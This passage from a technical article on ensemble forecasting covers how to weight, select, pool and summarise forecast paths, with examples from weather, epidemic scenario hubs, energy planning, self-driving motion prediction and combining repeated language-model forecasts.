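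In the first period, MicroDuet ranked first for all three variables at both lead times. The difference was largest for rain, where the corrected models of all six participating weather centres did worse than climatology. The average of the six had positive skill, but MicroDuet's skill of 0.06 to 0.07 was twice as high in week three and three times as high in week four. MicroDuet also ranked first in the second period when averaged over the three variables. Across both periods, Talib and colleagues found it significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based model for every variable and lead time. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid had few significant advantages except for rain.

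These comparisons cover 26 weeks. The significance test treats the weeks as independent, but if the differences in score had a correlation of 0.3 from one week to the next, 26 weeks would provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones. The results are unlikely to be due to chance, however, because they agree with the nine years of hindcast tests.

MicroEnsemble lost its lead in the third period, from March to May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*, which lists the teams CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers. The team reports on its ECMWF page, *MicroEnsemble*, that a problem with input data led it to submit poor forecasts in those months. This is a practical drawback of corrections that are retrained every day and depend on the latest observations, because a fault in the data passes directly into the forecast. More recently, Envision announced in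 its press release *远景天机气象大模型登顶ECMWF人工智能气象竞赛* (2026) that its Tianji model, which combines physics with AI, had come first in the latest round.

In its review of the first year, ECMWF emphasizes correction and the combination of different models. The number of teams that beat climatology rose from five in that year's first period to seven in its second. From its second year, the Quest will also ask for forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation and of the number of days with tropical storms.

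PoET's part in MicroDuet deserves some caution because Guan and colleagues trained it on ten-member hindcasts and applied it to 100 members, a change in ensemble size that caused problems in the ECMWF experiments. Their network had different inputs and settings from ECMWF's, and it did well in 2024 with 100 members, so any harm was smaller than the benefit. PBC also corrects the probabilities afterwards, which could partly compensate for a wrong spread.

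### Weighting members

Weighting keeps every path whole, which is its main attraction over correcting each step. Each member gets a weight *w*, the weights add up to 1, and the chance of an event is the total weight of the members in which it happens. The price is a smaller ensemble. If the members are independent with variance *s*², the weighted mean has a variance of *s*² times the sum of the squared weights, so the ensemble is worth

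$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted members. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1/0.38 = 2.6. If one of 100 members has a weight of 0.3 and the rest share the remainder equally, the effective number is only 10.5.

Weighting members by past accuracy requires a reason to expect that accuracy to persist. If member 7 is simply the seventh random draw, there is no such reason, because nothing connects it to the seventh draw in earlier forecasts. Past accuracy can be informative if something about the member stays the same between forecasts, such as its trained network or parameter values.

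Even then, equal weights are hard to beat. Suppose two models have independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11. The ideal weights, 0.55 and 0.45, give an error variance only 0.9% lower than equal weights do. If the weights are estimated from 20 past cases, the estimation error raises the variance by about 5%. Unequal weights are worthwhile only when the models differ greatly in quality or the record is long.

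The forecaster can also weight members by how well they fit observations made since the forecast began. If an observation *o* has an error with standard deviation τ, the appropriate weight for a member with value *x* is proportional to

$$e^{-(x-o)^2/2\tau^2}$$

How much this helps at the horizon depends on what makes the members differ. The shop's forecast from 120 had an expected figure of 116 for the first month. If the real figure is 111, giving weight only to the paths near 111 lowers the forecast for month twelve by 0.4, because sales return to their average. In the earlier drift example, every path keeps its own drift. If the real series is 20 above expectation at step 100, about half of the excess probably comes from the drift, so the weighted forecast for step 400 rises by 50.

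Matching several quantities at once quickly reduces the number of usable members. The table is for 1,000 members, observations one standard deviation from the ensemble mean, and a τ of half the spread.

| Independent quantities matched | Effective number of members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 420 |
| 3 | 74 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | about 1 |

A map of ocean temperatures contains far more than ten independent quantities. Weather centres therefore start a new ensemble from the new observations instead of reweighting the old one. Reweighting makes more sense for simulations that take too much computing to rerun, and then only if the weights depend on a few broad features.

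Members should also be free of bias before they are weighted. In the shop with the outdated average, some paths will be near the true figure of 90 after six months, but only because their random shocks happened to be negative. By month twelve, these paths will have risen back to 97 on average, so giving them more weight hides the bias for a few months but doesn't remove it.

### Keeping only some members

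Selection is a form of weighting in which some members get zero weight and the rest get equal weight. Climate scientists have tried it mainly at long lead times, where the raw ensemble mean has little skill. Mikhail Dobrynin and colleagues (2018) applied it to seasonal forecasts of European winters. They predicted the winter North Atlantic Oscillation statistically from autumn conditions, including ocean temperature, Arctic sea ice, snow cover and the stratosphere, then kept only the members whose oscillation was close to that prediction. The mean of those members was considerably more skilful than the full ensemble mean.

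Doug Smith and colleagues used a similar method in 2020 for forecasts several years ahead, but took the target from the ensemble itself. They scaled up the ensemble's weak average signal to a realistic strength and kept the 20 members closest to the result. This is one way to deal with the signal-to-noise paradox, because the selected members have an oscillation of the right size and the temperature and rain that go with it.

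Rashed Mahmood and colleagues (2022) started with more than 200 climate projections whose natural fluctuations were unrelated to the real ones. They kept the projections whose recent pattern of ocean temperatures resembled the observed pattern, which roughly aligned the simulated fluctuations with reality. The selected projections had significant skill for the following 10 to 20 years and did better than the full set. Over the first decade, their skill was comparable to that of forecasts started from the observed ocean state, which take much more computing.

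Readers can easily credit the ensemble with skill that came from the predictor. If a statistical forecast of the oscillation has a correlation of 0.6 with reality, the mean of the members closest to that forecast will have about the same correlation, whatever the model's own skill. The model contributes the weather that accompanies a given oscillation. The ensemble's forecast of the oscillation should therefore be compared with the statistical forecast alone, and its forecast of a variable such as temperature in Norway with a regression on that statistical forecast, which needs no ensemble.

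Selection also removes spread that the forecast needs. If the oscillation is measured in standard deviations and the predictor has a correlation of 0.6, the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. But if the forecaster keeps the five of 30 members closest to the prediction, and the prediction is near average, the spread of those five is only about 0.13. An ensemble of these members would be far too narrow for the oscillation, and probably too narrow for everything related to it. The exponential weights above avoid this if τ equals the predictor's real error, because members further from the prediction then keep some weight.

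Short records make the choice of predictor the weakest step. Seasonal hindcasts often cover 20 or 30 winters. Over 20 winters, the best of 20 useless predictors will typically show a correlation of almost 0.5 with the outcome by chance. Leaving out one winter at a time doesn't help if the forecaster chose the predictors after looking at all the winters. The same applies to the number of members kept, the months that define the predictor and the region used for matching. Trying many combinations and reporting the best one will show a gain even if selection has no value.

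A fair test of selection repeats every choice within each training period and scores the selected members on winters not used for training. It also compares them with the full ensemble after ordinary correction, since part of the apparent gain may come from removing a bias or restoring a weak signal, which regression can do without discarding any paths. The test should include probability scores such as the CRPS, because correlation does not detect a collapse in spread. On present evidence, selection is most defensible when the predictor has a physical link to the forecast quantity and the starting ensemble has hundreds of members. With 30 members and 20 winters, correcting all the members is safer.

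## Turning the paths into one forecast or a few scenarios

Most people who rely on an ensemble want one number, a chart, or a few possible futures to plan for, rather than a thousand paths. A summary that suits one question can be badly wrong for another. Many mistakes come from averaging the paths and then reading a peak, a date or a risk off the average, instead of calculating that quantity for each path first.

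### Matching the summary to the question

Suppose a hospital uses 100 paths to forecast its number of flu patients on a day in February. In 90 paths, it has 100 patients. In the other ten, a new strain arrives and it has 1,000. The median is 100 and the mean is 190.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the median) | 81,000 | 90 |
| 190 (the mean) | 72,900 | 162 |

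The mean has the lowest expected squared error and the median the lowest expected absolute error, so the better choice depends on how the forecast will be scored. Neither is much use for deciding how many beds to prepare. If a missing bed does 19 times as much harm as an empty one, the best number of beds is the 95% quantile, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95, which is 1,000 beds in this case.

The forecaster estimates the probability of an event as the share of paths in which it happens. A central estimate can hide large differences in risk. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* combined projections from several teams for a county with 200 hospital beds. The median peak in hospitalizations was about the same whether the county stayed closed or used a two-week intervention, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% if it stayed closed and 34% with the two-week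 intervention.

Forecasting peaks, dates or the uncertainty of a total requires a calculation on each path. For example, to forecast the height of an epidemic's peak, the forecaster finds the highest value in each path and then takes the median or a range of those values.

### Averaging week by week

In an ensemble of epidemic curves, half the paths might peak at 100 cases in week 10 and the other half at 100 in week 20, with each outbreak lasting only a few weeks. Averaging the paths week by week gives a curve with two peaks of about 50, although every path has a single peak of 100. A health service that prepared for the average curve would have half the beds it needed and would wrongly expect a second wave.

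*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) shows that percentiles have the same fault. Its example is an invented island, Transmithaca, whose one million inhabitants know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The island's epidemiologists run simulations that differ only in the starting date, then plot the median and percentile ranges for each day. The islanders use that chart to prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, even though every simulation peaks above 4,000.

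The percentiles are correct for each day, but on any one day most of the simulated outbreaks are before or past their peak, so the few at their peak lie outside the central range. Daily percentiles describe whole curves well only when the curves don't cross, meaning the highest curve on one day is the highest every day.

Juul and colleagues tested this on three ensembles from Denmark's official COVID-19 forecasting in 2020, which differed in their assumptions about social distancing. The curves came from a deterministic model with parameters drawn from plausible ranges. If the curves never crossed, 25% of the peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their day. The actual share was 67% in the worst-case ensemble (500 curves of daily hospital admissions), 54% in the moderate ensemble and 38% in the best-case ensemble. The daily percentiles therefore understated the peaks most in the worst-case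 ensemble.

### Charts for whole paths

The usual chart also misleads because a reader who sees a 90% range for each of twelve months may think the real series has a 90% chance of staying inside the band all year. If the months are independent, the chance is only 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%. Under the shop's sales rule, where neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 50%.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to build a band that contains whole paths. For each path, the forecaster finds its largest distance from the centre of the ensemble, measured in units of that month's spread. The band extends *c* spreads above and below the centre in every month, where *c* is the 90% quantile of these distances. For twelve independent, normally distributed months, *c* is 2.62, compared with 1.645 for a 90% range calculated separately for each month. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation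 of 10, the band runs from 74 to 126, while the monthly ranges run from 84 to 116. The band contains 90% of the model's paths, but it contains 90% of real outcomes only if the model is right, so Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise checking it on past data.

A band around a centre line still suits epidemic curves poorly, because the centre line may have a shape that no epidemic follows. Juul and colleagues instead propose *curve boxplots*, which rank entire curves from the most central to the least central. The procedure is:

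1. Draw some curves at random from the ensemble, for example 50 out of 500.
2. Find their envelope, the area between the lowest and the highest of them at each time.
3. Give a point to every curve in the ensemble that lies entirely inside the envelope.
4. Repeat the draw, for example 100 times, and add up the points.
5. Plot the envelope of the half of the curves with the most points.

A curve that leaves the envelope for even one day gets no point in that round, so curves with an unusual shape end up at the bottom of the ranking. In a milder version, a curve earns credit for each day it is inside the envelope. Juul and colleagues halve this credit with every further week of lead time because near-term forecasts are more reliable. Forecasters can also rank the curves by the feature that matters to them, such as peak height, and treat the curve with the median peak as the most central.

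The choice of ranking can change a curve boxplot considerably, and Juul and colleagues say that the merits of each ranking still need to be investigated. Whatever the ranking, the envelope can also hide the shape of individual paths. If some paths peak at 100 in week 10 and others in week 20, the envelope reaches 100 in both weeks. That height is correct, but a reader can't tell that each path has only one peak. Drawing a few individual paths on top of the envelope solves this.

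A table of risks is often more useful than any band. For the Danish worst case, Juul and colleagues counted the share of curves that stayed at or above a given number of daily admissions for at least a given number of consecutive days. The chance of reaching 200 admissions on any day was below 50%, and the chance of 400 or more a day for 40 days in a row was below 1%. A hospital can compare these figures directly with its capacity.

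### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

When the paths come from several models or several trained networks, each group of paths gives its own distribution for next month's sales. The forecaster can combine these into one distribution with a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the groups give to each value, or with quantile averaging (also called Vincent averaging), which takes the same quantile from every group and averages the values.

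Suppose one group gives a bell curve centred on 0 and another gives one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their 90% quantiles are 1.28 and 5.28, so quantile averaging puts the combined 90% quantile at 3.28. Doing this for every quantile gives a bell curve centred on 2. The pool instead has two humps, at 0 and 4.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
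| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1 |
| Chance of a value between 1 and 3 | 16% | 68% |
| Chance of a value above 4 | 25% | 2% |

The variance of an equally weighted pool is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \text{average of the groups' variances} + \text{variance of the groups' means}$$

which is 1 + 4 = 5 in this example. For bell curves, the standard deviation of the quantile average is just the average of the groups' standard deviations. The distance between the groups has no effect on it. They could be centred on 0 and 400, and the combined forecast would be as narrow as before, centred on 200.

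Single paths can only be pooled. At any one step, a path puts all its probability on one value, so all its quantiles equal that value. Averaging the quantiles of a hundred paths would therefore give only their mean, with no spread. Quantile averaging makes sense only after sorting the paths into groups, each with its own spread.

Pooling also keeps the paths whole, whereas quantile averaging gives a separate distribution for each step, and the forecaster then has to relink them with a copula. When the groups have similar shapes and spreads, the forecaster can avoid the copula by shifting every path in a group by the difference between that group's mean path and the overall mean path, then pooling the shifted paths. For the two bell curves above, this gives exactly the quantile average.

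### What the disagreement means

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) proves that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but a lower variance. On forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident.

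But averaging quantiles can produce ranges that are too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and quantile averaging keeps the combined range narrow even when the experts disagree widely.

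*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to choose how to combine forecasts when there are no outcomes to test against. If the groups are noisy estimates of one distribution, their disagreement is like sampling error, and averaging should remove it. If they represent different possibilities, such as fading and lasting immunity, the combined forecast should keep the disagreement.

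To show how much this matters, the calculation uses five models that each forecast a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of their means is also 10. In the first row, every model's mean is the correct mean plus an independent error. In the second row, one of the five models is right, but nobody knows which.

| Source of the disagreement | RMSE of the combined mean | Standard deviation of the pool | Standard deviation of the quantile average |
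|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors around the correct mean | 11.0 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Five possibilities, one of them right | 13.4 | 13.4 | 10.0 |

A good forecast has a standard deviation equal to its RMSE. When the models make independent errors, the pool is 22% too wide and the quantile average is 9% too narrow. When one model is right, the pool has the correct spread and the quantile average is a quarter too narrow. The forecasts look identical in both cases, so the forecaster has to know why the models differ to choose between the two methods.

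Networks that differ only in their training seed are close to the first row. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, combined such networks in simulations and wind gust forecasts, and quantile averaging did better than the pool. They also extended the method by adding a constant and rescaling the quantiles, fitting both adjustments on data not used to train the networks. This can correct a bias or wrong spread shared by all the networks, which plain averaging does not.

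The calibration of the individual groups matters as much as the source of their disagreement. A pool of groups that are each well calibrated is too wide unless they all give the same forecast. But if each network is overconfident, the extra width can bring the pool's spread closer to the error, so forecasters should not always shrink the differences between seeds.

On a chart of cumulative probability, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging them along slanted lines, which gives a result between the two. It seems sensible to estimate the angle from past forecasts if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the forecaster still has to judge what the disagreement means.

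### A simulated outbreak

Howerton and colleagues tested their argument on an imaginary disease in a population of 1,000. They used four models with different average transmission rates, from 1.2 to 1.8. In one version of the experiment, people lost their immunity after about 26 weeks on average in two of the models and kept it in the other two. The team ran each model 100,000 times and combined the four distributions in both ways. They then used the CRPS to score the results against simulated outcomes from ten possible truths, which covered five transmission rates, each with and without fading immunity.

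The total number of cases in a year was likely to be either 500 to 1,000, if the epidemic died out after one wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if the disease persisted. The pool had a hump in each range, but the quantile average put its second hump between 1,000 and 1,500, where few of the simulated totals fell. The pool scored better than the quantile average for 84% of the outcomes.

The best way to combine the four models depended on which feature of the epidemic was being forecast. Quantile averaging scored better on the height of the peak in 54% of the outcomes, and in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. The largest wave comes before immunity has had time to fade, so the models' forecasts of the peak differed only because of their transmission rates, and their distributions had similar shapes.

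Howerton and colleagues also added a fifth model with an extreme transmission rate of 2.4. An outlier like this widens the pooled forecast, and *trimming* reduces its effect. At each value, the forecaster drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities and averages the rest. If five models put the chance of fewer than 500 cases at 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 34%, the ordinary pool gives 8% and the trimmed one 2%. Trimming improved the pool's score for 69% of the peak-case outcomes. But it discards the outlier's probabilities whether the outlier is a mistake or the only model to include a real danger.

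The outcomes in this experiment came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, so they nearly always fell within the range the models covered. The outcome of a real epidemic may fall outside that range.

### Epidemic scenario hubs

Public health agencies face these choices whenever they combine projections from several teams. In a scenario hub, the organizers specify a few possible situations, such as a new booster campaign with or without a new variant, and each team projects the epidemic under each one. Forecasters read the probabilities as conditional on the scenario. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* found that the accuracy of the hub's projections varied widely, partly because some scenarios matched what happened better than others.

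At first, hubs collected a set of quantiles for each week. The European COVID-19 hub switched to whole paths in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*. They used projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, with three models for each target, and nearly all models supplied 100 paths per scenario. In 10% of the 5,920 paths, total cases or deaths exceeded those of the year before. Weekly quantiles could not have provided that figure or the size and timing of peaks.

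Sherratt and colleagues then combined the models in three ways. They pooled all the paths, built a linear pool from the quantiles, and took the median of the models' values at each quantile, a method common in short-term forecasting. The first two gave almost the same weekly ranges. All three agreed on the centre of the distribution, but the median of quantiles had a far lower upper tail. For Spain, the top of the 98% range averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people in the pool of paths and 173 in the median of quantiles.

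Taking a median across three models causes this gap. If their upper limits are 150, 170 and 2,000, the median is 170, and it would still be 170 if the third limit were 200. The high paths for Spain did not occur that winter, but a single winter can't show whether their probability was too high. A planner who saw only the median of quantiles would not have known that one team considered a very large wave possible.

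The US hub's *Data submission instructions* for a round on differences between racial and ethnic groups require 100 to 300 representative paths from each team. Identifiers on every path show which values belong to the same simulation across weeks and population groups. One identifier can also link paths in different scenarios that share the same parameters.

Pairing paths that share parameters across scenarios makes comparisons between the scenarios much more precise. Suppose a year's hospitalizations have a standard deviation of 200,000 in each of two scenarios. If the paths are unrelated, the difference between the scenarios has a standard deviation of 283,000. If they are paired and have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 89,000.

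If every team submits the same number of paths, pooling them gives each model equal weight and produces the linear pool, as Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. If one team sent 300 paths and another 100, simple pooling would give the first team three quarters of the weight, so the organizers should draw the same number from each or weight the paths. Whole paths also let hubs adjust the weights as new data arrive, which *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* does for US flu projections.

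These hubs' experience fits the argument about disagreement. Shandross and colleagues report that simple pools tend to be too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead, and that hubs adopted the median of quantiles as their main method for short-term COVID-19 forecasts. For projections many months ahead, a trimmed linear pool did best because the individual models were more overconfident. The models start from the same recent data and differ mostly by small errors over a few weeks, but over a year their assumptions about immunity and behaviour lead to different epidemics.

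### A year of COVID-19 projections

Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, report projections that can be compared with what happened. In spring 2024, nine teams projected hospitalizations and deaths for the following year under six scenarios, each pairing faster or slower evolution of the virus with one of three vaccination policies. The hub used a trimmed linear pool to combine the models.

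In the scenario with fast evolution and no vaccination campaign, the projection was 931,000 hospitalizations, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 1.3 million. Offering the vaccine to everyone reduced the average projection by 104,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 55,000 to 153,000. The second interval is much narrower because it is for the vaccine's average effect across models, and comparing each model's projections with and without the campaign cancels most of the uncertainty about the size of the epidemic.

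The ensemble forecast the main peak between December 2024 and mid-January 2025. Instead, a marked summer wave peaked in the second half of August, and a smaller one followed in January. The 95% ranges for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of the observed values. A forecast can therefore pass a week-by-week coverage test while getting the shape of the year wrong, which would matter to a hospital planning its winter staffing.

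Loo and colleagues suggest that the cause was an assumption in the scenarios. All the models had the virus escape immunity at a constant rate or in frequent small steps, but in fact a variant with a strong advantage appeared in the summer and one with a much weaker advantage appeared in the winter. Because the teams shared the assumption, adding more models or averaging them differently would not have corrected this.

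### Reducing an ensemble to a few scenarios

When paths fall into distinct groups, describing the groups is often best. In July 2022, the US Scenario Modeling Hub (2022) reported that not all of its models projected a significant peak from a hypothetical new variant. It separately reported when the peak would come in the models that did. A single median curve would have shown a modest rise that few of the models projected.

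*Clustering* finds such groups automatically. The forecaster chooses a measure of distance between paths and a number of groups, and an algorithm puts nearby paths in the same group. Each group's share of the paths serves as its probability. If 620 of 1,000 equally likely paths have an early peak, the early scenario gets a probability of 62%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points from sampling.

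Each group then needs one path to represent it. Averaging the group's paths still flattens the peak, though less severely, so it is safer to use the member path closest to the group's centre. ECMWF does this when it sorts its medium-range ensemble into up to six weather scenarios for Europe.

The scenarios depend on how the forecaster measures the distance between paths when clustering them. Two epidemics that are identical except that one starts five weeks later are far apart if the distance is the sum of their weekly differences. But they are the same scenario for someone who cares only about how many hospital beds are needed, so for that purpose the forecaster should cluster the paths by the height of their peaks.

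Clustering algorithms also find groups where none exist. If sales follow a single bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, asking for two clusters produces one centred on 92 and another on 108, each with a probability of 50%. These look like a bad and a good scenario, although the most likely figure is 100. The two scenarios together have a standard deviation of only 8, so they also understate the uncertainty. Before describing clusters as separate futures, the forecaster should check that few paths lie between them and that the same groups appear in another sample of paths.

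Energy planners reduce ensembles for a different reason, which is to save computing time. They use optimization programs to decide, for example, which power stations to run. These programs must process all the demand scenarios together, so the computing time grows quickly with the number of scenarios. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (2003), Jitka Dupačová, Nicole Gröwe-Kuska and Werner Römisch looked for the smaller set of scenarios, with new probabilities, that lies closest to the original distribution.

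One of their approaches removes paths one at a time. At each step, it multiplies each path's probability by its distance from the nearest other remaining path, then removes the path with the smallest product and adds its probability to that nearest neighbour's. The table shows five equally likely paths for two months of sales reduced to three.

| Path | Sales in the two months | Probability before | Probability after |
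|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 92 | 20% | removed, added to B |
| B | 98, 96 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 104, 106 | 20% | 40% |
| D | 105, 110 | 20% | removed, added to C |
| E | 120, 130 | 20% | 20% |

C and D are the closest pair, at a distance of 4.1, followed by A and B at 4.5. The expected total for the two months barely changes, from 211.4 to 211.6. Its standard deviation falls from 21.7 to 20.5 because the differences within each pair have disappeared. In tests on electricity demand, Dupačová and colleagues found that removing half the scenarios still left a relative accuracy of about 90%.

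The method keeps E because E lies far from the other paths. It would be much more likely to remove a path with a probability of only 0.1%, even if that path contained the blackout that the planner most needed to prepare for. Forecasters should therefore calculate risks from the full ensemble before reducing it, and keep any dangerous path as an extra scenario with its own small probability.

### Six paths for a moving vehicle

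Self-driving cars need to reduce an ensemble many times a second. The software predicts where surrounding vehicles and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds, but the planner can consider only a few possibilities for each. Averaging the sampled paths is dangerous because if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path runs into it.

The self-driving company Waymo has a motion benchmark that covers eight seconds and accepts at most six paths for each vehicle. Waymo's model MotionLM, which Ari Seff and colleagues presented in 2023, generates movements step by step, much as a language model generates words. It uses several separately trained networks to sample many joint futures for the interacting vehicles, then merges these futures. The merging procedure repeatedly picks a path with many close neighbours and sets them all aside as one group. Each group's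 size determines its probability.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh, Kratarth Goel and colleagues at Waymo studied a family of models that also generate paths step by step, trained on 500,000 hours of driving. Drawing more samples from a small model and clustering them made it competitive with a larger model up to a point, beyond which the larger model used computing power more efficiently.

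### Scoring only the best path

Developers of these systems often report a *best-of-K* score, which is the error of whichever of the *K* predicted paths came closest to the real one. A car at a junction may turn or go straight, and the score rightly avoids penalizing a forecast that includes both for the one that didn't happen. But it has two serious faults.

First, best-of-six scoring rewards paths that are too spread out. Adding a path can never worsen the score, even if the path is impossible, such as one through a wall. With the number fixed at six, developers can improve the expected score by spreading the paths more widely than the outcomes. Suppose a month's sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The six values with the lowest expected best-of-six squared error are about 81, 90, 97, 103, 110 and 119. Their standard deviation is 12.5, so anyone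 who read them as six equally likely outcomes would overestimate the uncertainty by a quarter. The two outermost values should each have a probability of about 7%, rather than one sixth.

Second, the score does not depend on those probabilities. Suppose a car goes straight 90% of the time and turns left or right 5% of the time each. Two forecasts contain the same three paths, but one gives the correct probabilities and the other gives each path a probability of one third. Their best-of-three errors are identical. Their average Brier scores, which sum the squared differences over all three manoeuvres, are 0.185 for the first and 0.667 for the second. A planner that relied on the second forecast would brake too often for turns that rarely happen.

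Argoverse 2, another driving benchmark, adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final distance error of the best path, where *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to that path. This is better than ignoring probabilities, but with more than two paths it encourages overconfidence. A developer who believes that three manoeuvres have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% minimises the expected penalty by stating about 61%, 35% and 3%. This happens because the penalty depends only on the probability of the best path, not on how the rest is divided among the others.

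The full Brier score over the manoeuvres doesn't have this fault. For the paths themselves, developers can use the energy score with the stated probabilities as weights:

$$\text{ES} = \sum_i p_i\lVert x_i-y\rVert - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

An absurd path with a substantial probability now makes the score worse on average. Including a rare but possible turn worsens the score only slightly if the turn is given a small probability, and improves it when the car does turn.

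## Combining repeated forecasts from a language model

A language model can forecast events for which nobody has equations or a long data record, such as whether a government will call an early election. The model searches the news, reasons about it in text and gives a probability. It usually gives a different probability when asked again. Averaging about ten answers removes most of this variation, but in the best-documented system the variation accounted for only about 4% of the error.

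### Why the runs differ

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) name three sources of variation between repeated forecasts. The model picks each word at random from its own distribution, searches can return different results, and the hardware introduces small numerical differences that users generally cannot prevent. Fixing the sampling seed may therefore not reproduce a run, although it would reproduce a path in an ordinary simulation.

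Searching can magnify a small early difference because each result shapes the next query. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran one forecasting system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. All five runs started at 50%. One fell to 5% after its first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding the US president's order and the changed label on Google Maps. It ended at 28% after concluding that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update. The other four runs did not reach this conclusion, and their final forecasts averaged 64%.

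Forecasters can also create variation by rewording the question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, found that a majority vote across one model's answers to several wordings was consistently more accurate than a vote across several models. But their tests used yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known, where a new wording can correct a misreading. The result may not carry over to forecasting, where a model may be wrong because it never found the relevant news, which rewording can't fix.

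### How a run differs from a simulated path

A run's research resembles a rollout in that each step feeds into the next, but the steps work through evidence instead of simulating the future. The run ends with a probability for the event, whereas a simulated path ends with the event either happening or not.

Averaging achieves less for a language model's probability forecasts than for simulated paths. Suppose an event has a 30% chance. A single simulated path gives 0 or 1, so its expected Brier score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A language model that answers 30% gets an expected score of 0.21 from one run, which is the best possible. Finding the 30% from simulated paths requires averaging many of them, but averaging a language model's answers only removes the scatter around the answer it tends to give.

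The spread of repeated probability forecasts shows how unstable the model's judgement is, not the range of possible outcomes. Ten runs that all answer 50% have no spread, yet the forecast is as uncertain as it can be. If the runs instead range from 20% to 80% with a mean of 50%, the average forecast is the same but the model's judgement is less stable.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater that combines runs in several stages. It uses ten agents, each a separate run of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3. Each agent chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again if necessary and gives a probability. A supervisor, another run of a model, then looks for disagreements in their reasoning and searches further to settle them. A final formula moves the probability away from 50%.

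The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The full system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The difference is not statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106.

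Alur and colleagues also tested the stages separately on the ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, in the test of averages | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest run | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| One run, in the test of supervisors | 0.1199 |
| A model picks one of the ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model combines the runs without new searches | 0.1168 |
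| A supervisor searches again | 0.1125 |
| Final formula, in a comparison that starts from the plain mean | 0.1076 |

The three kinds of average score practically the same. The two single-run scores differ because each comes from a random choice of one run per question. With 498 questions, that choice alone produces a standard error of roughly 0.002, so the gap of 0.0017 between them could easily be chance. The choice of baseline matters for judging the supervisor. The supervisor improves on the single-run score of 0.1199 by 0.0074, but on the mean of ten runs, which it keeps unless it is highly confident in a change, by only 0.0015.

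### The limit of averaging

For any set of forecasts of one event, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their variance. The mean therefore has a lower squared error than the forecasts have on average whenever they disagree. In the WorldAtlas example, the runs had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The mean's squared error was 0.57² = 0.32, about 0.04 lower than the average squared error of the single runs. The one run that ended at 28% was much more accurate than the mean, with a squared error of 0.08.

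The same identity shows how much more could come from extra runs. Let *V* be the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over questions, and *B*<sub>∞</sub> the Brier score of the mean of endlessly many runs. If the runs are independent draws, the mean of *K* runs has an expected score of

$$B_K = B_\infty + \frac{V}{K}$$

One run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. The difference of 0.0042 is 0.9 × *V*, where *V* is the variance between runs, so *V* is about 0.0047 and the standard deviation is about seven percentage points. Subtracting *V* from the single-run score gives about 0.1135, the limit as the number of runs grows.

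| Runs | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1159 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1145 | 80% |
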